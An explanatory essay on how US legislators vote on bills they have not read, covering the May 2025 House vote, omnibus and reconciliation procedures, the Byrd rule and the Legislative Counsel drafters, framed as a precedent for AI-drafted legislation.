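# Unread bills and legislators' dependence on staff as a precedent for AI-drafted law

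## What legislators vote on, and why most of them have not read it

A legislature makes law by voting on the text of a bill, which can run to hundreds or even thousands of pages. In the US Congress, as in many parliaments, members regularly vote on bills that they have read only in part or not at all. They rely on what they are told by the lawyers who drafted the bill, the staff of the committee that handled it, party leaders, the officials who estimate its cost, and lobbyists who care about particular clauses. Each of these people knows some of the text, and a member can ask them questions.

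### The House vote of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which carried much of President Trump's domestic programme, by 215 votes to 214. *Belated Republican Objections to the One Big Beautiful Bill*, in the magazine Reason, reports that the bill ran to 1,037 pages and nearly 200,000 words and that the vote took place shortly before 7 a.m. The final version had reached the floor at 10:40 the previous evening, according to *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (The New York Times, 2025). The clerk read out the title, and the rest of the bill was "considered read" under the resolution that set the terms of debate, according to the official transcript, the Congressional Record (2025). Members had the text in two parts, a committee print and a separate amendment that changed it. On 30 May the accounting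 firm KPMG noted in *Full text of "One Big Beautiful Bill Act" as passed by House* (2025) that the late tax changes had been in two different versions of the bill until the House released a single official copy.

Within two weeks, two Republicans who had voted yes said that they had not known what was in it.

Mike Flood of Nebraska told a town hall in his district that he had not read portions of a bill he voted for. The first questioner cited section 70302. As the television station 3 News Now reported in *Congressman Mike Flood tells crowd he didn't read portions*, the section would have stopped federal courts from spending appropriated money to enforce a contempt citation against anyone who disobeyed an injunction or temporary restraining order, if the judge had not required security when issuing the order. Security is money that the party seeking an order puts up to cover the other side's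 losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The section also covered orders already in force. "This provision was unknown to me when I voted for that bill," Flood said.

Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia followed on 3 June. The bill barred states from regulating artificial intelligence for ten years, and she wrote in a post that she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there" (Washington Examiner, 2025). One changed vote would have defeated the bill, though leaders might have cut the clause if they had learned of an objection that night. Both clauses were later removed in the Senate.

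Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, advised reading things before voting on them, and Mark Pocan of Wisconsin told Greene, "You own that vote." She replied that none of her critics had "said a single word about this clause until I went public", as FOX 10 Phoenix reported in *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). She was wrong, because Brendan Boyle of Pennsylvania had already told the House, at what he said was 3:45 a.m., about a provision "that blocks States from regulating artificial intelligence". But his speech suggests that Democrats were also still learning what the bill contained. He presented the clause as one of many that "we are discovering", although he was the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, which had sent the bill to the floor.

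Nebraska's other two House members, both Republicans like Flood, also supported the bill. Don Bacon told 3 News Now that he had known about the contempt provision and was "totally fine if the Senate strips it out"; he had voted for the bill because of taxes, defence and border security. Adrian Smith knew about the provision, at least by then, and approved of it. Flood's regret suggests that he would have voted differently had he known, but Bacon's answer suggests that knowing about one provision often would not change a member's vote on a bill this size, because each member gets one vote on the whole package.

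### Fourteen hours of text

Greene's excuse was that "it's hard to read over 1,000 pages when things keep changing", and the arithmetic supports the first half of it. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words a minute for silent reading of English non-fiction. At that speed, 200,000 words take 14 hours. Members had about eight, enough for an average reader to get a little past the middle. To finish in time, a member would have had to read more than 400 words a minute without a break. *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a review of speed-reading research, gives 200 to 400 as the usual range for good readers with a college education. The eight hours were not free either, because the House finished voting on another measure at 2:49 a.m. and then debated the bill for the rest of the night.

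The second half of the excuse is weaker. Reason found the AI clause on page 491 of a report that the Budget Committee had distributed on 20 May, two days before the vote. The New York Times pointed out that the contempt clause had left committee three weeks before the bill passed. A determined member could have found fourteen hours for reading in that time.

She would have needed to read the sections themselves, though, because the table of contents was little help. The bar on state regulation was headed "Artificial intelligence and information technology modernization initiative". The contempt clause was headed "Restriction on enforcement" and came near the end of the Judiciary Committee's title, under "Other Matters". PolitiFact put the AI section at 450 words, or about one in every 440 words of the bill.

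Some members objected to the haste at the time. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, complained on 21 May that leaders wanted a vote on the bill that day, while people were "still" negotiating and writing its major provisions. Congress's own analysts also needed more time. The Congressional Research Service published its account of the tax title alone, *Tax Provisions in H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), on 27 May, five days after the House voted.

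### Why reading is not understanding

A member who had found time to read the U.S. House of Representatives' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* would have found that much of it looked like section 10007. That section is a single sentence of 24 words, which the average reader can read in six seconds. It amends section 16(a) of the Food and Nutrition Act of 2008, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Administrative cost-sharing and quality control*.

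| | Wording |
|---|---|
| The bill | Section 16(a) "is amended by striking '50 per centum' and inserting '25 percent'" |
| The law before | The Secretary of Agriculture may pay each state agency "an amount equal to 50 per centum of all administrative costs" |
| The law with the change made | The Secretary may pay each state agency an amount equal to 25 percent of all administrative costs |

The bill's sentence doesn't show what the 50 per cent is a share of. A reader has to look up the older statute to learn that the programme is SNAP, the federal food aid that many people still call food stamps. The percentage is the federal government's share of what states spend on running it. The fuller text at FindLaw shows that these costs include certifying the households that apply. The reader then has to calculate the effect on the states, which is in neither the bill nor the statute. If the federal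 share falls from half to a quarter, the states' share rises from half to three quarters, so they pay 50 per cent more.

The sentence also lacks a starting date. A reader must know that a federal statute without one normally takes effect when the president signs it, and must consider that some states have already set their budgets. Somebody added a date before the bill became law. The current wording, in Counsel Stack's *Administrative cost-sharing and quality control*, keeps the federal share at 50 per cent through fiscal year 2026 and lowers it to 25 per cent from fiscal 2027. In May 2026, more than ten months after the signing, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service sent every state agency a set of questions and answers about this one change (*Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the Big Beautiful Bill Act*, 2026).

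Even a reader who knew the old law and the date would miss part of the effect of section 10007 if she skipped the section before it. Section 10006 would have made states pay part of the food benefits themselves from fiscal 2028, normally 5 per cent, but 25 per cent in a state whose payment error rate reached 10 per cent. Together, the two sections would have cut funding for the offices that prevent errors and charged states more for making them. She could not learn by reading whether states would have hired more checkers, found the money elsewhere or accepted the penalty, but an official who runs a state food-aid office would have had a fair idea.

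### Four things that "reading the bill" can mean

People who complain that a legislator did not read the bill tend to conflate reading the text, knowing its provisions, understanding their effects, and being answerable for the vote.

A member may read a provision and learn very little from it, as section 10007 shows. To know a provision, a member only has to be able to say that it is in the bill and roughly what it does. A colleague can tell them that in a sentence, as Boyle tried to do with the AI clause. Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the tax-writing committee, was looking for this kind of knowledge when he challenged Republicans to take an exam on the late additions.

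Understanding a bill's effects takes information that is not in the bill. How far section 70302 would have weakened the courts depends on how often judges ask for security, information the section does not contain. On the health provisions, Neal advised every member to telephone the local hospitals and ask how much of their income came from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. That is a sensible way to find out what a bill does without reading it.

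Members can leave reading a bill to staff, along with much of the knowing and understanding, but the vote alone makes them answerable, and nobody else can take the blame for it. About 300 people came to hear Flood, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Congressman Mike Flood faces critical constituents at Seward town hall*, and they booed him for a clause he had not written. Greene had to defend her vote in a committee hearing the day after her post, according to Mediaite's *Marjorie Taylor Greene Gets Cornered in Hearing*.

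Flood and Greene lacked the easiest of the four to supply. Somebody who knew the clause and knew that Greene would object to it could have warned her in one sentence before the vote, and she would not have needed fourteen hours with the text.

### From idea to vote

The idea for a bill may come from a member, a constituent, a government department or a trade association. The member's personal staff, who are political employees of that office, turn the idea into instructions. Legislative counsel, who are nonpartisan lawyers employed by the legislature, turn the instructions into statutory language. The member then introduces the bill, and it goes to the committee that covers the subject, where most bills stop. If the committee takes up a bill, its staff prepare the hearings and the markup, the meeting at which members propose and vote on changes. The Congressional Budget Office, with the Joint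 Committee on Taxation, produces the official estimate of what the bill would cost or raise, called the score.

Party leaders and their staff then decide whether the bill reaches the floor. They also have a large influence on the layover, the time between publication of the text and the vote. In the House, the Rules Committee sets the terms of debate and can change the text, as it did in May 2025. Lobbyists may get involved at any of these stages, often with their own wording. The other chamber follows a similar process, and both must agree on identical text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill.

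The 2025 Act went through reconciliation, a budget procedure and variant of this route that lets a tax-and-spending bill pass the Senate by simple majority. Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* notes that both chambers first adopted a budget resolution in April, the House by 216 to 214. Eleven House committees each supplied one title of the bill, and the printed bill still names the committee at the head of each title. GovInfo's *History of Bills and Resolutions* gives the later dates: the Budget Committee reported the combined bill on 20 May, the House passed it on 22 May, the Senate passed an amended version by 51 to 50 on 1 July, the House accepted that version on 3 July, and the president signed it the next day.

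Reconciliation is one of several ways to put many subjects to a single vote. An omnibus bill joins many measures, often unrelated, and passes or fails as a whole. A must-pass bill is one whose failure would have consequences that few members accept, such as a government shutdown. Legislators attach riders to such bills, which are provisions on other subjects that would usually not pass alone. In Britain, ministers make a good deal of law as delegated legislation, under powers that an Act of Parliament gives them.

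At each stage there is a knowledgeable intermediary, someone who has read at least part of the text, knows why it says what it says, and can take questions about it. A printed summary can't take questions unless someone is there to answer them. Two exchanges in the early hours of 22 May show how this works. Democrats had been asking who wanted the bill to remove a $200 tax on gun silencers, and shortly after 4 a.m. Andrew Clyde of Georgia told the House that he did, and gave his reasons. Earlier, the Budget Committee's chairman had said that the people coming off the rolls were in the country illegally or were able to work and did not. Boyle answered that his side had just checked with the Congressional Budget Office, and that none of the 13.7 million people it expected to lose health coverage were undocumented immigrants.

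Such people do not guarantee that a member will know what is in a bill. Some House members knew about both the AI clause and the contempt clause before the vote, but Greene and Flood either were not told or did not ask. Greene said she had trusted her Republican colleagues. Political scientists call this taking a cue, which means relying on a signal from a trusted person or group instead of studying the bill. They also describe the member as a principal, who delegates a task, and the staff member or drafter as an agent, who carries it out knowing things that the principal does not. This makes it hard for the principal to check the agent's work. How well a member can do so depends largely on legislative capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, time and money that a legislature has for understanding and making law.

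AI systems can now write both the text of a bill and the summary that a busy member reads instead. What made it tolerable for legislatures to pass bills most of their members had not read, and does it still apply when an AI system drafts them?

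## How separate bills came to be packed into a few very large ones

For nearly two centuries Congress passed its annual spending bills one at a time. It combined them once, for fiscal 1951, to try to save time, and went back to separate bills the next year. The current practice began in 1982, when Congress put three of the spending bills for fiscal 1983 into a single law. The Congressional Research Service's *Omnibus Appropriations* (2024) counts 36 such omnibus laws from then until fiscal 2024. They contained 276 of the 525 regular spending bills due in that period, including 147 of the 149 that became law from fiscal 2012 on.

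### Twelve bills and a deadline

The twelve regular appropriations bills fund most federal agencies for a year at a time. Each covers a group of agencies or subjects, such as defence or agriculture, and all are due by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts. Congress last finished the whole set on time for fiscal 1997. When the bills are late, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, as the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2023) explains. The day the stopgap runs out becomes the new deadline.

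By then there is rarely time to debate twelve bills separately. Party leaders and the senior members of the appropriations committees settle the open questions in one negotiation and put the result into one bill. According to the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee, the four top party leaders negotiated the omnibus of March 2018 largely in secret. It went through almost no committee process, and both chambers passed it after limited debate with no chance to amend it. A member who disliked one clause could either accept it or vote against funding the government.

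Someone had usually studied the contents of these packages, though. Most of the bills in them started in the appropriations committees, and the Congressional Research Service traced how far each of the 147 bills had advanced before leaders added it to an omnibus.

| | Approved by the appropriations committee | Passed by the full chamber |
|---|---|---|
| House | 139 (95%) | 72 (49%) |
| Senate | 103 (70%) | 17 (12%) |

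So the committees' members and staff had reviewed most of the material and could answer questions about it. Other senators had much less reason to know it, because 130 of the 147 bills had never passed the Senate before they came back in a package. The negotiators could also change what the committees had approved.

### How Congress funded fiscal 2026 and 2027

Congress passed four spending laws for fiscal 2026, and funding lapsed three times. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations Watch*, the first shutdown lasted 43 days and ended on 12 November 2025 with a law that combined three full-year bills with a stopgap for everything else. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2026 Enacted Legislation* lists two more packages, one of three bills and one of five. The last law covered only Homeland Security.

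Leaders had tried to combine that bill with others too. In January 2026 the House voted on it separately, 220 to 207, then attached it to a larger spending bill and sent the package to the Senate. Senators removed it and passed the rest. Democrats would not fund Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or the Border Patrol without changes to immigration enforcement, and the department went partly unfunded for 76 days, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Spending Laws Finally Complete* (2026) recounts. On 30 April the House approved a version that left out both agencies, using a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted.

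Republicans then funded the two agencies through fiscal 2029 by reconciliation, with votes of 52 to 47 in the Senate and 214 to 212 in the House. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) calls it unprecedented to provide their operating money in a bill that had not gone through the appropriations committee. In an ordinary year, that committee's staff examine the agencies' budgets.

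Congress passed its first stopgap funding bill for fiscal 2027 a month early, by 370 to 48 in the House and 90 to 6 in the Senate, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New Deadline*. House Appropriations Committee chair Tom Cole called the bill "simple by design". The bill also extended programmes for flood insurance, highways, veterans and trade with Haiti, and delayed a change to the legal definition of hemp, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026).

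Congress mostly did not use the extra time the stopgap gave it. On 30 November 2026, with the money due to run out on 11 December, the House had passed three of the twelve full-year bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. By then the White House budget office had sent Congress a list of exceptions for another stopgap, to run until 31 March, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). That stopgap would leave the final package to the Democratic majorities elected in November. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate committee, released drafts of all twelve bills between 10 and 16 November, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Members can read these drafts ahead of time, though the text they eventually vote on may differ.

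### Reconciliation, step by step

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate because opponents can filibuster, keeping debate open until 60 senators vote to end it. Reconciliation avoids this by limiting debate time. Liam Donovan, a political strategist quoted in WXXI News' *Senate Republicans start debate on ICE funding package* (2026), says it has become "the preferred tool over the past 25 years".

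Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution, which instructs particular committees to write legislation that changes spending, revenue or the debt limit by a stated amount over a stated period. The resolution cannot require specific policies. The Budget Committee then combines the committees' parts without substantive changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026).

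In recent years, the House Rules Committee has allowed one to three hours of general debate on reconciliation bills and few or no amendments. The Senate may take up a reconciliation bill on the day a committee reports it, although most other bills must wait a day. Senators may then debate the reconciliation bill for up to 20 hours.

A bill with these privileges attracts provisions that could not pass any other way. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia complained that one reconciliation bill contained 122 items that had nothing to do with its purpose. The Senate adopted what became known as the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to "extraneous" matter. A provision is extraneous if it meets any one of six tests:

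- It does not change spending or revenue, or the terms on which the government spends or collects money.
- It raises spending or cuts revenue when its committee has not met its budget instructions.
- It lies outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it.
- Its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects.
- It would add to the deficit in years after those the bill covers, without savings in the same part of the bill to offset it.
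- It changes Social Security's retirement, survivors' or disability programmes.

If the objection succeeds, only the offending words, sometimes a single word, are removed from the bill. Keeping those words in the bill takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's expert on its rules, advises on what counts as extraneous. Before the bill reaches the floor, she and Senate staff search it for violations, a review known in Congress as the "Byrd bath". They check whether each provision belongs in a reconciliation bill, not whether it is wise or whether members know about it. The rule also does not apply in the House.

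The fourth test causes the most argument. In 2015 the House passed a reconciliation bill to repeal the individual mandate, the requirement that most people have health insurance or pay a tax penalty. The parliamentarian advised that the repeal was extraneous. Repealing both this mandate and a similar one on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but she considered that small compared with a change affecting 270 million people. The Senate kept the mandates and cut the penalties to zero. She allowed this, though the Congressional Research Service notes that some people argued it had the same effect.

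Rulings like this give drafters a reason to write a policy as a number. The first test, about changes in spending or revenue, also makes a bill harder to follow. Senators have used it to strike short titles, tables of contents, findings and statements of policy, which would tell a reader what a bill is for and where to find things. In 2025 the Senate minority leader, Chuck Schumer, used the rule to remove the name "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", according to Ballotpedia.

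When the 20 hours run out, senators can keep offering amendments in what they call a vote-a-rama. They vote on these amendments without debate, according to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The vote-a-rama on the immigration money in June 2026 lasted 18 hours. Much of it concerned a Justice Department fund of nearly $1.8 billion to compensate people who said they were victims of political prosecution. Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an amendment to limit who could receive the money. It won 52 to 47 but failed because it needed 60 votes. Republican leaders had taken $1.46 billion of Justice Department funding out of the bill, so amendments about the department no longer counted as relevant to it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Immigration bill passes without curbs on 'anti-weaponization' fund*. None of the Democrats' amendments passed, though they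 may have been useful in campaigns.

After that, the House can accept the Senate's version, or the two chambers can negotiate. Getting from budget resolution to law has taken between 28 and 385 days, with an average of 148. From 1980 to February 2026, Congress considered 29 reconciliation bills and enacted 24. The immigration law of June brought the totals to 30 considered and 25 enacted.

### Fewer laws, each carrying more

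From fiscal 2012 to 2024, Congress enacted 149 regular spending bills in 20 laws, of which 18 were packages and two were single bills. Had Congress enacted each bill separately, as it used to, there would have been 149 laws. A falling number of laws is therefore poor evidence that Congress is legislating less.

Members with small bills have fewer opportunities to pass them. In the first half of 2026, members introduced 4,159 bills and joint resolutions, and Congress enacted 32 public laws, about one for every 130 proposals, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). It therefore makes sense for many sponsors to get their text into a larger bill. The political scientist Glen Krutz called his 2001 book on omnibus legislating *Hitching a Ride*. Of the 18 spending packages, 11 included at least one whole division on a subject unrelated to that year's appropriations.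 The fiscal 2023 package has 27 additional divisions, lettered M to MM.

Combining bills makes the resulting laws long. The U.S. Congress' *Homeland Security and Further Additional Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), enacted in April, contains one of the twelve regular spending bills and leaves out two of the department's main agencies, but it still takes up 38 pages of the Statutes at Large, the official series of enacted laws. Twelve bills of that size in one law would fill more than 450 pages.

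People in Congress call the textbook route of committee hearings, markup and open floor debate "regular order". Scholars call departures from it "unorthodox lawmaking", the name that political scientist Barbara Sinclair gave them and the title of her book. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Regular Order"*, the textbook route still exists, but procedures that party leaders direct have partly replaced it.

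### What drives the packing

Scholars and people who work in Congress variously blame missed deadlines, the filibuster, divided government, polarisation and the power of party leaders for these large bills. These factors have overlapped for decades, so the long-term trend can't separate their effects, and individual years are more helpful.

Congress missed the October deadline for fiscal 2006, and the Senate needed 60 votes to end a filibuster, as it does today. Every regular spending bill still became law separately, which has not happened since. So neither a missed deadline nor the filibuster is enough to produce an omnibus.

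Congress passes omnibus spending laws even when one party holds the House, the Senate and the presidency. It did so for fiscal 2018, 2022 and 2023, putting all of each year's full-year spending in a single law. Party control seems to matter more for which kind of package leaders choose. Of the six reconciliation bills that passed Congress between 2010 and 2025, five came from a party that held all three, according to Ballotpedia's *Budget reconciliation process in U.S. Congress*. The sixth came from a Republican Congress, and a Democratic president vetoed it.

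The 2026 immigration funding is the clearest evidence of the filibuster's effect. Under the ordinary rules, Democrats blocked funding for ICE and the Border Patrol. A few months later, the same Senate passed it with 52 votes through reconciliation, where 51 were enough. The filibuster pushes a majority party's own priorities into reconciliation, though it may not create omnibus spending bills by itself.

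Polarisation would help to explain why the 60-vote hurdle matters more than it did in 2005, since it makes votes in the other party harder to find. Sinclair traced it to stronger and more uniform parties and, as the Wilson Center's *Policy Gridlock* reports, thought that much of what people call dysfunction was democracy working as it should. The evidence that polarisation causes bills to be packed together is weaker. It rests largely on timing and on insiders' accounts. One staff member, for example, told Curry and Lee that "the politics of each party's base" had made regular order impossible.

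The last possible cause is the leaders themselves. Wolfensberger (2013), in *Regular Order Is a Political Rorschach*, observes that both parties promise regular order when they are in the minority and drop it once they have a majority, because it is easier to pass what they want without it. This fits the record, but many of the packed bills pass with votes from both parties, which we wouldn't expect if leaders packed them mainly to force through their own party's measures.

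### The case for packages

Suppose one party wants more money for defence and the other wants more for housing. If the defence bill passes first, its supporters have no further reason to vote for housing, so the housing side won't agree to go second. Combining the two in one bill solves the problem, because each side gets its money only if the other does. Party leaders can also trade across subjects, whereas a committee that needs money for a programme isn't allowed to take it from another committee's programme.

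The long-serving members and staff whom Curry and Lee interviewed gave other reasons as well. They said that closed negotiation is quicker, gives opponents fewer chances to turn a committee meeting into a show, and lets negotiators try out an offer without it being leaked. One staff member wanted "back-room discussions outside the view of the lobbyists", who can follow an open markup line by line. Lee took a similar view before a House committee on modernising Congress. In *Congressional Transparency* (2019), she offered "a cautionary note" about openness and admitted that this was an uncomfortable position to be in.

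The two also tested the common belief that regular order produces bipartisan laws and unorthodox procedure produces partisan ones. They traced the history of 621 important laws from 1987 to 2016 and scored each one separately on how far Congress had developed the bill through the traditional committee process and how far it had used traditional, open procedures on the floor. They then checked whether the final vote had split along party lines.

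Curry and Lee reported in 2018 that laws that leaders wrote behind closed doors were about as likely to win bipartisan votes as laws that came through committee. Laws passed under more closed floor procedures were somewhat more likely to split the parties. Even under the most closed procedures, 56 per cent of laws in the House and 52 per cent in the Senate passed on a party vote, so nearly half had considerable support from both parties. Curry and Lee published the full study in 2020 as *What Is Regular Order Worth?*, and a book, *The Limits of Party*, in the same year.

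This is good evidence against the idea that packages are mainly a partisan weapon, but the study covers only bills that became law, so it leaves out any package that collapsed because one party felt shut out. Packaging bills may also make the resulting laws less popular. In the experiment reported in *Congressional Processes and Public Approval of New Laws*, people who read about the hardball tactics behind a law approved of it less than people who read only about the law, especially if their party might have disliked it anyway.

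The study measures how members voted, so it offers very little evidence of what they knew. Two parties can agree on a package that few of their members have read. The Senate's 90 votes for the September 2026 stopgap, for example, don't show whether those senators had studied the hemp clause or had only heard that the bill would keep the government open. Secrecy protects the negotiators, but it also keeps the text from everyone else until late, and the defence of it assumes that members can rely on whoever took part in the talks.

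## The legislative lawyers who write the text

The leaders who negotiate a large package decide what it should do, but other people usually write the text. In Congress, these are mostly lawyers in two nonpartisan offices, the House and Senate Offices of the Legislative Counsel. *The Congressional Bureaucracy*, a 2020 study of Congress's nonpartisan staff by the law professors Cross and Gluck, reports that members and committees use these offices for nearly every bill, resolution and amendment, though they are not required to.

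### From bullet points to statute

A drafter usually starts with an outline from a member's or committee's staff, often in bullet points, and has to find out what it leaves open. Suppose the outline says that families should get $1,000 towards childcare. Wade Ballou, who led the House office from 2016 to 2024, says that a drafter has to know whether the money is a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant", as reported in The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. A $1,000 credit takes $1,000 off a family's tax bill. A $1,000 deduction takes $1,000 off its taxable income, which saves $220 if the family pays tax at 22 per cent. An exclusion exempts some income, such as childcare money from an employer, from tax. A grant can reach families that owe no tax. All four fit the outline, but they would cost the government very different amounts.

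Definitions raise similar questions. If a bill pays money to "states" and defines a state as one of the 50, Washington DC and tribal nations may get nothing. The staff member who wrote the outline may want that, or may never have thought about it.

The drafter must also fit the policy into existing law, often by changing a few words of an older statute, as in the food-aid cut of 2025. Legislative counsel prepare the Ramseyer, the part of a House committee's report that marks a bill's changes to existing law, where members can see the old and new wording together.

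Drafters specialise by subject. Cross and Gluck note that drafters keep their vocabulary consistent within a subject but not across the U.S. Code. An omnibus bill may therefore have no single drafter who can explain all of it.

Cross and Gluck found that staff sometimes, but not always, come back with questions and changes once there is a draft. Warren Burke, the current head of the House office, writes in his *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* that drafting together is the main way his office teaches staff to understand and explain legislation, so that they can tell members whether a bill does what it is supposed to do. A staff member who has argued over a clause with its drafter is better prepared for a member's questions than one who only received the finished text.

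All this work is confidential. Federal law gives the House office an attorney-client relationship with the members and committees it serves, so a member can bring it a half-formed or unpopular idea without worrying that opponents will hear about it. The office works for both parties and must be impartial. But confidentiality limits what other members can learn. If one of its lawyers drafted the contempt clause in the 2025 bill, that lawyer may have known the reason for its wording, but could not have told Mike Flood what the client had asked for.

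In tax law, drafters used to ask their questions before any text was written. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes this process under Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members might begin with a "conceptual markup", at which they discussed the policy without statutory language. Hussey then grilled the staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives. He and a colleague, John Buckley, wrote the statute only after that. Bill Archer, who chaired the Ways and Means Committee, ended the purely conceptual markup in the mid-1990s, when the committee began to require statutory language beforehand. Members then had the actual wording to discuss, but it could now be written before anyone had settled the policy.

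Hussey's statutes were no easier to read than today's. Around the Second World War, tax drafters had moved from narrative prose to targeted amendments, and a bill could be what the legal scholar George Yin calls "just a series of snippets". The experts who worked on these bills also wrote the accompanying committee reports, which members used to make decisions about the text.

### Why Congress hired its own drafters

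Congress had no drafting office until just after the First World War. In 1911 Columbia University set up a fund to study legislative drafting and do drafting work for governments. In 1916 the fund sent Congress a law professor, Middleton Beaman. The Ways and Means Committee, which was struggling with increasingly complicated tax law, welcomed him, and other members soon relied on him too. Congress made the service permanent in the Revenue Act of 1918, partly because the committee felt that Congress should not be "a mendicant on Columbia University". It gave each chamber its own branch, largely to stop the Senate from taking up most of the drafters' time. The head of each branch had to be appointed "without reference to political affiliations".

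Congress's drafting offices grew too slowly to keep up with the New Deal and the Great Society programmes of the 1960s. Lawyers from executive agencies filled the gap, so the executive often drafted the laws it would later carry out. In 1965 a member of a joint committee on reform complained that Congress had to ask the executive for technical help even with a bill it had originated. During the debates of 1970, Thomas Rees of California told the House that his state's legislature had employed 46 attorneys in its drafting office when he served there, and that he thought the House had 14.

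The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 gave the House office a new charter, and Congress funded more staff in 1972. By the time of Cross and Gluck's study, the House office had 56 attorneys and the Senate office had 34. The executive branch sometimes borrows Congress's drafters for major proposals, as it did for President Clinton's health care bill in the 1990s.

Britain still has the arrangement that Congress wanted to escape. Despite its name, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel is part of the government, and its lawyers draft the government's bills on instructions from departments. Cross and Gluck note that the executive drafts most bills in parliamentary systems. British drafters can question officials as closely as Hussey questioned staff, but they do it on behalf of a minister. A backbench MP who wants to know why a clause is worded as it is has to ask the minister or rely on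 the department's explanatory notes. The minister does at least have to take the bill through Parliament and defend it.

### Who decides and who writes

Before her work with Cross, Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman surveyed 137 congressional drafters about how Congress drafts statutes and how drafters assume courts will read them. *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* appeared in two parts, in 2013 and 2014. Twenty-eight of the respondents worked in the Legislative Counsel offices, and others were political staff or worked for the Joint Committee on Taxation. One respondent said, "No staffer drafts legislative language. Legislative Counsel drafts everything." Respondents said that Legislative Counsel drafted 99 per cent of statutory text.

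That estimate comes from people inside the process, and "drafts" includes a good deal of rewriting, because lobbyists and law firms often supply text as a starting point. Still, the division of labour seems real. When Cross and Gluck interviewed twenty political staff several years later, they heard again that members generally take no part in drafting and that even senior policy staff don't usually write the words. The people who know what a clause is for are therefore often different from the people who know why it is worded as it is, and a member with a hard question about it may need to talk to both.

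Between 2017 and 2019, Cross and Gluck confidentially interviewed more than twenty people with key roles in nine nonpartisan offices. They also interviewed political staff as a check on bias. They conclude that members "virtually never read statutory text" but do read other documents that staff write. This is the impression of well-placed observers rather than a measurement, since Cross and Gluck interviewed staff and not members.

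They also point out that staff keep working on the text after the vote. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which had 13 employees at the time, arranges new laws into the U.S. Code. It reorders sections and tidies the language of many statutes, and it typically moves statements of purpose into the notes.

Gluck and her co-authors think courts should consider how Congress really works when they interpret a statute. Textualists, who hold that judges should apply the enacted words and not search for an intention behind them, mostly weren't persuaded. In *Inside Congress's Mind* (2015), John Manning, a leading textualist scholar, argued that the survey didn't remove his long-standing doubt that a body of several hundred people has a single specific intention that a court could reliably discover. He had warned in an earlier article that relying on committee reports in court would tempt legislators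 to put things there and avoid the constitutional process for making law.

Other critics questioned how much the findings mattered. Ryan Doerfler, in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (2017), argued that the details of the legislative process are largely irrelevant to interpretation. The same year, William Baude and Stephen Sachs argued more narrowly that when courts use a rule of interpretation because it describes how people normally write, evidence that drafters don't write that way counts against the rule. Other rules, in their view, are part of the law and apply whether or not a drafter has heard of them.

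Cross and Gluck reply that textualists can't dismiss committee reports as the work of staff, because staff also write the statutes and members are more likely to have read the reports. They are right, but this doesn't refute Manning's argument, which depends on what members vote on rather than what they read. Congress enacts the text of a bill, not the report. Textualism makes the drafter more important to a member who hasn't read the text, because a court will hold everyone to the drafter's words even if the summary the member relied on described something else.

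### A larger and less experienced office

In the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, the House office prepared 30,494 bills, according to Burke. Members introduced 10,564, so about two in three drafts were never introduced. The office also prepared 21,484 amendments. Bills and amendments together came to about 380 documents a year for each of the 68 attorneys it had in 2024, or three every two working days. Many of these are presumably short, or close copies of earlier bills, but some are very long. The annual defence bill for 2025 left its committee at 1,008 pages. Members then proposed more than 1,387 amendments, and the House agreed to 338 of them, which brought the bill to 1,484 pages.

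The office has hired quickly to keep up. Burke's figures show how that changed its experience:

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 47 | 53 | 59 | 68 | 73 |
| Average experience in years | 15.5 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

New recruits account for much of the fall in average experience. The office's total experience, calculated by multiplying the number of attorneys by their average experience, rose from about 730 years in 2018 to about 880 in 2025. Burke's percentages imply that the number of attorneys with less than ten years' service rose from about 19 to 41, while the number with thirty years or more fell from about nine to seven.

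Cross and Gluck report a much longer average tenure for Legislative Counsel, about double the 12 or 13 years they give for the Congressional Research Service. Their figure covers the offices of both chambers and measures something different from Burke's average for the House attorneys, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence that tenure has declined.

The experienced attorneys who know an area of law best must also train newcomers in it. Burke calls this a "training bottleneck" and says it is especially hard on teams that already have too much work. In fiscal 2025 the office planned to hire 11 attorneys instead of the usual four to six. Four of them had worked there before, so they could draft and teach immediately. Burke also says the workload leaves too little time for drafting sessions with House staff. As a result, fewer people in members' offices have worked through a bill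 with the lawyer who wrote it.

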